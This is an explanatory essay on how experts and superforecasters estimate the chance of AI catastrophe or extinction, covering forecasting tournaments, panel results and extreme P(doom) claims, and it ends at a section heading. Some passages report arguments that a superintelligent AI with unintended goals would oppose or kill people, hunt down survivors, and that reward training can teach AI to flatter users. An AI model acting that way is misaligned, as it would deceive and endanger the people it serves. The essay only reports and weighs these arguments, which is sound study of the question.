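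The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody took extra precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures.

These numbers sound much worse than the AI Impacts results because they cover only five years, but they also include less severe outcomes. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost more than $100 billion could qualify. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10 percent.

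Experts' estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how the question defines a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2050, the median estimate was 5 percent if AI progressed rapidly and 1 percent if it progressed slowly. These differences are reasonable because the questions describe different events, but it is misleading to quote all of these figures as "the risk of AI catastrophe".

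The five levels of harm may also have influenced the Delphi answers. An expert with no clear opinion who spread her probability evenly would give catastrophe 20 percent, without any particular reason to think it that likely. With ten levels, only one of them catastrophic, she would give it 10 percent. This could help explain why even the least worrying of the 24 risks got more than 5 percent.

Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, this method would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this because they did not ask for the combined probability and because the same events could cause several of the harms.

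### The search for a better format

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's estimates might be too high or too low. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Institute listed finding and validating better methods for eliciting such forecasts as one of its research goals.

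Researchers connected with the Institute later compared formats on more ordinary questions. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people to forecast numerical quantities by giving either probabilities or quantiles, which are values the quantity has a stated chance of falling below. Each person answered two sets of questions twice, several surveys apart, with the formats swapped the second time. Because the same people answered the same questions both ways, this design can isolate the effect of the format, which the public survey on extinction could not. But a format that works well for ordinary quantities won't necessarily work for a one-in-a-million risk.

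In the 1977 experiments on causes of death, where the correct answers were known, people who gave odds of a million to one were wrong 4 to 10 percent of the time. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction is equivalent to odds of about 15 million to one against it, so there is little reason to trust that answer more than the 5 percent estimate. The evidence doesn't establish that either format is more accurate for very rare events.

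A test of question formats would need events with known frequencies, both common and rare. If researchers asked only about rare events, such as lightning deaths, any format that pushed answers down would look accurate, even if it made people say "1 in a million" about a 5 percent risk. We don't know whether the risk of extinction from AI is closer to 5 percent or to one in a million, so a useful format has to work for both.

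Better incentives might make people think harder about their answers, but nobody can reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction. Reciprocal scoring gets around this by rewarding panels of accurate forecasters for predicting each other's predictions. In a randomised experiment, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary Brier scoring. But it can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. If asking for percentages pushes both panels towards 5 percent, each will be rewarded for answering 5 percent.

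## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and what its forecasts got wrong

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to estimate the chance of disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, and to try to persuade one another. Nobody can check their estimates for 2100 yet, but some shorter-range questions now have answers. The tournament is therefore one of the few cases in which people who stated a P(doom) also have a forecasting record on related subjects.

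*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Each superforecaster team later merged with an expert team for another round of debate, and then everyone made new individual forecasts. The tournament had 59 questions, many with several deadlines. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would move people's views "in the right direction".

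The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. For both reasons, the expert group may have been more worried than their colleagues at large.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

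Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, partly because forecasters wait so long to learn how accurate they were. The Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own estimates and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored better the closer these predictions were.

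Suppose Dana puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent, but guesses that the typical superforecaster will say 0.5 percent and the typical expert 3 percent. If those guesses are right, she scores very well, even though her own estimate is far from both. The method gives her a reason to understand how other people think, but no direct reason to state 20 percent rather than 2 or 50, because her payment doesn't depend on that number.

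The experiment in which reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring only partly supports the way the tournament used reciprocal scoring. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the experiment's setup was closer to a different method.

In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, and 0.24 percent among the best fifth of the AI experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI forecasts with the Institute, says this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if people with this skill also make more accurate long-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they do.

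These scores may also have partly measured something else. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Anyone who assumes that others share their views will also score well if those views are typical. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so this assumption would have helped sceptics whether or not they were right. It can't explain everything, because the best predictors gave estimates below the medians of both groups, although the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

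### The estimates, and how far apart they were

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for AI, in percent:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
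| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

Experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. For all causes combined, experts gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

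The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, or from how they use very small probabilities, rather than from knowledge about AI. The question materials also listed earlier estimates of the risk from AI, several of them 5 percent, which may have pulled some answers towards that figure.

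Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 4 percent for nuclear weapons, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors. In most of the tournament's surveys on how to divide money or researchers between risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Even superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI at a fraction of a percent did not usually think people should ignore the risk.

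Individual forecasts varied much more than the medians did. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Much of that range has little practical meaning, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion, and forecasters who gave either figure probably just meant "no". The spread among the AI experts matters more, because their estimates ran from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two much lower answers. Their median of 3% therefore doesn't represent a consensus.

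### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views, despite the rewards for persuasion. If each group had considered the other roughly as reliable as itself, learning that the experts were eight times as worried should have made the superforecasters more worried and the experts less so.

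They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

The overestimate was a mistake about something the researchers could check. The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people has no reason to make unusual predictions about the next two years, so she would produce the same pattern without being biased.

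Some participants had more mundane explanations. The debate took place in written comments spread over dozens of questions. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that he noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He would have preferred to discuss a few decisive questions, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

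Better discussions might have changed more minds, but new developments in AI didn't change many either. The Institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each deadline separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. The biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

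| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10 percent chance do happen, but four such results together look like strong evidence against the forecasts. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

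The four results weren't independent, because all of them depended largely on how fast language models improved at reasoning. A system that can win gold at the Olympiad will probably do well on the other three tests. If the Olympiad result had guaranteed the rest, the chance of all four would have been the chance of that one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The truth is somewhere between full independence and complete dependence, but probably much closer to one large error than to four separate ones. A good forecaster who works on many subjects should expect to make an error like that now and then.

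Another early miss probably had the same cause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and leaked information indicated that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $63 million to train.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

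Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have fallen around the third percentile of the participants.

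Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster is right until the first disaster, so its success on these questions isn't evidence that a rare disaster won't happen.

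### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether the better short-run forecasters were more or less worried about long-run risks. The Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the better forecasters had been clearly less worried, that would have been some reason to trust low estimates.

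The results on these 38 questions therefore don't justify dismissing either the people who gave high estimates of extinction risk or those who gave low ones as poor forecasters. But they also don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging that risk, or that every estimate is equally credible.

The researchers could easily have missed a weak link between forecasting skill and worry about AI. Suppose the true correlation is −0.3, and luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions. The researchers could then expect to observe a correlation of only −0.3 × √0.25 = −0.15. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations nearly that large.

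The choice of questions also matters. The overall score combined AI benchmarks with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a link that existed only for AI. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI didn't make extreme short-range forecasts. When worried and unworried people give similar answers about the next two years, they get similar scores, even if they disagree widely about 2100.

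A better test would use near-term questions on which the two sides disagree. To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, and collected 75 whose answers ought to change people's views on the risk. Even then, accuracy on near-term questions may not predict accuracy on long-term ones, a caveat that AI Impacts also gives about an older survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

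### The expert panel since 2025

The Institute now runs a survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to check expectations about AI more often. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer.

Its early results suggest that experts still underestimate what AI will be able to do. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is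 "substantially underestimating" progress.

The size of that miss is less certain than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, when the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different ones. Still, the experts had expected this score to take five years, and the question is decided by the best result on any set, so results on later, harder problems can't change the outcome.

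The next example is still unresolved. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. In April 2026 the best system could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. These forecasts imply that the figure would double about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already most of the increase the forecasters expected by the end of 2026, which was more than seven months away.

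Forecasting may be a third case. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasts. In July the Institute announced that AI had already matched them. Dominus (2026) disputes the significance of this result in *The copier line*. On the test's questions about prediction markets, forecasters see the current market price, and after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none that reliably improved on it. A system could therefore do about as well as anyone on those questions by copying the price. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, also thinks the Institute's summary overstated what the panel had said.

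These cases all involve software or tests of AI systems, so, like the four surprises of the 2022 tournament, they may share one cause. They don't show that experts underestimate everything about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters on the website Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

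Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The median superforecaster now expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with an 80 percent success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts about AI progress.

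The panel's median expert forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as top professionals, will arrive in 2050, and its median superforecaster says 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The question counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it exists. Questions settled by other people's opinions are easy to misread. If everyone gives an outcome a 30 percent chance, they should expect either nearly all of the panel or hardly any of it to say later that it happened, not 30 percent. The Institute had to correct an error about a question of this type in its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

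### Errors about capability and errors about catastrophe

These errors about AI all concern what systems can do or what they cost to build, not whether AI will kill people on a large scale. Before we can use them to judge a forecaster's low estimate of catastrophe, we need to know why the estimate was low.

Two people might both think extinction from AI is unlikely. Amir gives advanced AI a 10 percent chance of arriving this century and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, so he puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent. Beth gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving but only a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, so she puts the risk at 0.4 percent. If recent progress convinces them both that advanced AI is certain to arrive this century, Amir should raise his estimate to 20 percent and Beth should raise hers to 0.5 percent.

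The tournament's superforecasters were more like Beth. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. These are the medians for those who answered:

| | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

When superforecasters assumed AGI, their estimate rose more than fourfold, to 1 percent, so doubts about AI progress explained part of their low figure. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, and most of the gap came from disagreement about what would happen once such systems existed. The comparison is rough, because the question that assumed AGI didn't require AI to be the cause. It also covered AGI arriving at any time up to 2070. Superforecasters might have given a higher figure for AGI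 arriving in the next few years, which would leave less time to make it safe.

Judging by the teams' written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, much of the dispute was about questions other than how fast AI would improve. Participants who thought extinction unlikely said that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, that AI would have little reason to seek out remote villages, and that people would fight back and keep AI away from critical systems. Those who thought it more likely replied that AI could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, that it might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over control because doing so was efficient. Better AI results on mathematics tests help to predict how soon these questions will matter, but are little evidence of whether remote villages would survive.

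A forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress and still have overestimated the danger, or have predicted progress well and underestimated the danger. The tournament's results don't yet show how common either combination is. More of its questions will resolve in 2030, but if AI has caused no catastrophe by then, that will hardly show which group judged the risk better. The superforecasters gave a 99.99 percent chance of no AI catastrophe by 2030, and the experts 99.65 percent, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

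Another question for 2030 could be far more informative. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will say by then that AGI exists. If he does, that would favour the experts by nine to one, though again on a question about AI capability.

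## Predictions that AI catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible

Half of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster between about 1 and 25 percent. A few well-known people give estimates far outside that range, either at least 99 percent or at most 0.01 percent. Some of them are estimating the chance that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone if someone built it, while others also account for the chance that no one will build one.

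### The people who are almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. When he first met a New York Times journalist, he said there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill the journalist, according to the newspaper's profile of him, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Taken alone, that is a forecast of what will happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the conditional argument that if anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, with today's methods, it will almost certainly end human life.

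Someone could accept the conditional claim and still be hopeful, because governments might stop anyone from building such a system. Yudkowsky didn't sound hopeful in a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the problem of alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

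According to Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky also opposes giving specific probabilities of doom, partly because his own estimates have been very unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse that number.

Soares separates the two questions more clearly. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50 percent. He compared a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, in which he would know that he was going to lose but not which piece would deliver checkmate. But he doesn't think the catastrophe is inevitable. These views are consistent because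 he expects to lose only if someone builds a superintelligence. For example, if he gave a 60 percent chance that someone builds one within ten years, and a 99 percent chance that it then kills everyone, the overall chance would be about 59 percent.

Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years, which is some evidence that he believes what he says. But it doesn't show how sure he is, because someone who thought they had a 60 percent chance of dying before retirement would also have much less reason to save.

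One person's estimates can vary widely with the assumed conditions and the deadline. In Shapira's interview *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, the science educator Justin Helps gives about a 95 percent chance that an AI able to kill everyone would do so. He puts the probability of doom at 5 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2100.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimates. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* reports that he said 99.9 percent on a podcast, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as 99.99 percent. According to TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, he responded to Elon Musk's estimate of about 20 percent with 99.999999 percent. The lowest of his three figures means odds of about 1,000 to 1, and the highest about 100 million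 to 1. Moving from the lowest to the highest would require evidence that is 100,000 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, so he probably means "practically certain" by all three.

He argues, in part, that controlling AI would take a "perpetual safety machine", according to Business Insider. Developers would have to make every future system safe, not just the next few. If each year brought an independent 5 percent chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one in a century would be 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). For that chance to reach 99.999999 percent, the annual risk would have to be about 17 percent.

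This calculation depends on each year's risk being independent of the others. If there is a 10 percent chance that people find a lasting way to control AI, or never build a system capable of killing everyone, the total probability of catastrophe can't rise above 90 percent, however many years we add.

### The people who think it almost impossible

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, is the best-known sceptic. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports that his estimate is below 0.01 percent, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Axios more recently reported that he calls any guess a wild one but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

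These descriptions are consistent with very different risks. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in 100 million years, which is about one chance in a million per century, or a hundredth of 0.01 percent. The comparison with nuclear war is consistent with a much higher risk. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and someone who agreed with them could call 0.4 percent "a lot less likely".

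LeCun told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In a tweet quoted in a discussion of jai's *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous to humanity*, LeCun also argues that people can make superhuman AI safe, and that the risk from doing so imperfectly would be acceptable, like the risks of driving and flying.

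Cars and planes became safer because people learned from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would survive early failures, and neither side can point to an example involving a superintelligence.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023, without giving a probability, that it is a category error to think AI will decide to kill humanity, because software isn't alive and has no wants. But an AI could be dangerous without having wants in the human sense, just as a chess program reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent without wanting to win.

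A common argument against near-zero estimates starts with how soon superintelligence might arrive. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. If so, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence in those years at 0.01 percent must think that a superintelligence would have no more than a 1 percent chance of causing one. Such a low estimate is harder to defend over a longer period. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century, a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe over the century implies that it would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing one.

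One reader objects that the chance of superintelligence in any particular decade starts far below 1 percent, and that hardly any evidence raises it. This objection has been harder to defend since AI systems won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel now expects that if artificial general intelligence arrives this century, it will arrive by 2050.

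Others reject numbers altogether. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) criticises Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, for putting the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Gold points out that nobody has observed such an extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, estimates the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

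The lack of a track record is a stronger objection to an estimate of 99.99 or 0.01 percent than to one of 10 percent, because the extreme estimates require much more knowledge to justify. Anyone who calls the danger a category error is also making a confident prediction, even without giving a number.

Both sides have motives for defending their views, so motives don't settle which is right. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* suggests that LeCun's dismissal of the danger is to be expected from a company with as much at stake in AI as Meta, where he then worked. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent their careers arguing the opposite, and would also find it hard to admit they were wrong.

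### Being sure of an argument's conclusion and being sure of the argument

When someone says "99 percent", they may mean the probability their own argument implies, or they may mean what is often called an all-things-considered probability, which also allows for mistakes in the argument and for other people's disagreement.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo drew this distinction in a debate about *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel's critical review of Yudkowsky's predictions. Ngo said it was hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's arguments lead him to less accurate probabilities than other people reach from theirs, or whether he reports his probabilities unadjusted while others usually report all-things-considered ones. Based on his own reasoning, Ngo gave Yudkowsky's overall view of AI a 15 to 20 percent chance of being right. He thought his all-things-considered figure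 was similar, but only because deferring to Yudkowsky and deferring to people who think Yudkowsky is totally wrong cancelled out.

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he failed to see as far ahead as its authors did, so "the least I can do is update". He is changing his view because of their record as well as their arguments. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, presents himself as a Yudkowskian but puts his own probability of AI doom at 50 percent.

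Allowing for other views can raise a low estimate by a surprisingly large proportion, even when it moves the estimate only slightly towards the middle. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an example. Suppose you estimate 1 percent, but then decide there is a 90 percent chance that 1 percent is right, a 2 percent chance that 30 percent is right and an 8 percent chance that 0 is right. Your new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.5 percent. It has risen by half, even though you consider 0 four times as likely to be right as 30 percent.

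Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a simple formula for taking account of possible mistakes in an argument:

P(D) = P(D|A) × P(A) + P(D|not A) × P(not A)

Here D means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(D|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(D|not A) is the probability if it isn't. The second probability usually isn't zero, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

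Suppose an argument gives a 99.9 percent chance of catastrophe, you are 90 percent sure that it is sound, and your fallback is 20 percent. Then

P(D) = 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.919

or about 92 percent. To hold 99 percent, you would have to be about 98.9 percent sure that the argument is sound. Making the argument's conclusion more certain hardly helps. Even if it proved that catastrophe was inevitable, you would need to be 98.75 percent sure of it.

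The same formula applies to the sceptics. If an argument concludes that catastrophe is impossible, but you are only 90 percent sure it is correct and your fallback estimate is 5 percent, your estimate should be 0.5 percent, which is fifty times LeCun's 0.01 percent. The next table shows how much you would have to trust an argument to reach each of three estimates. In it, the argument for catastrophe, if correct, makes catastrophe 99.9 percent likely, and the argument against, if correct, makes it impossible.

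| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Trust needed to say 99% | Trust needed to say 1% | Trust needed to say 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.1% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 95% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 99.99% |

An estimate of 1 percent is therefore much easier to defend than one of 99 percent if you think catastrophe is unlikely without some special argument for it. If your fallback is 50 percent, the two estimates require almost the same trust. An estimate of 0.01 percent requires more trust than either of them in every row of the table.

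### How long a perfect record would have to be

We can judge how far to trust such arguments by checking how earlier ones turned out. Suppose someone has made n independent predictions with similar confidence, and all of them came true. If her real error rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce such a perfect record less than 5 percent of the time. For small r, this happens when n is more than about 3/r, so a perfect record of n predictions rules out error rates above about 3/n.

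| Claimed confidence | Error rate allowed | Predictions needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | about 60 |
| 99% | 1% | about 300 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The predictions would also have to be about similar questions. Three hundred correct predictions about next month's elections wouldn't show that someone can be 99 percent sure what an unprecedented technology will do. Nobody has made 300 confident long-range predictions about new technologies and seen them all resolved, let alone all turn out correct. LeCun would need 30,000 such predictions, all correct, to support his 0.01 percent estimate this way.

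The limited evidence on people who say they are 99 percent sure suggests that they are overconfident. In the 1977 quiz experiments, such people were wrong 13 to 27 percent of the time. But a good track record isn't the only thing that can justify confidence, and the pessimists have good replies on this point.

### Claims that deserve 99 percent

Someone who buys one ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets should be 99.99999 percent sure that it won't win. She can be this confident without having bought 30 million tickets before, because she knows how the draw works and how few of the possible results would make her win.

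Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about AI. In their view, training gives an AI a collection of unintended goals, and for almost any goal, people would be in the way because they use resources and might interfere. Human survival would then be like a winning lottery ticket, and giving it a 50 percent chance because the future is uncertain would be the same mistake as giving a ticket a 50 percent chance because it either wins or loses.

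We know how a lottery draws its numbers, but whether training would give AI dangerous goals in nearly every case is still in dispute. Bentham's Bulldog points out that developers reward good behaviour in many situations and can watch what a system does and correct it. Evolution, which pessimists often compare to AI training, did neither. Harms replies that today's systems seem friendly because they are too weak to do much harm, and that rewarding an AI for answers people like can teach it to flatter them.

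Soares's chess comparison has the same limit. He can be sure of losing to Carlsen because thousands of games show that amateurs lose to grandmasters. The comparison supports a high P(D|A), the probability that people would lose to a superintelligence that opposed them, but it is no evidence about P(A), the probability that a superintelligence would oppose them.

The pessimists also object to falling back on 20 percent. They argue that not understanding a technology is no reason to expect it to turn out well. If engineers who don't understand rockets build one and put people on it, their ignorance makes a disaster more likely. Yudkowsky's defenders accuse more hopeful researchers of treating ignorance as a reason for optimism. Those researchers often can't name an alignment method that they expect to work, but still hope that one nobody has thought of will turn up.

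This is a strong reply. A person with a fallback of 90 percent needs to be only 91 percent sure of the main argument to reach an estimate of 99 percent. But the fallback has to cover every way the argument could be wrong, and some of those are reassuring. Superintelligence may be much harder to build than it seems, ordinary training may work well enough, or governments may ban it. If people would be safe in even a third of these cases, the fallback can't exceed 67 percent, and the person would need to be 97 percent sure of the main argument. The rocket comparison also assumes that the engineers launch before they have learned from any tests, which is again disputed for AI.

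### Five ways out, and an estimate of 2.6 percent

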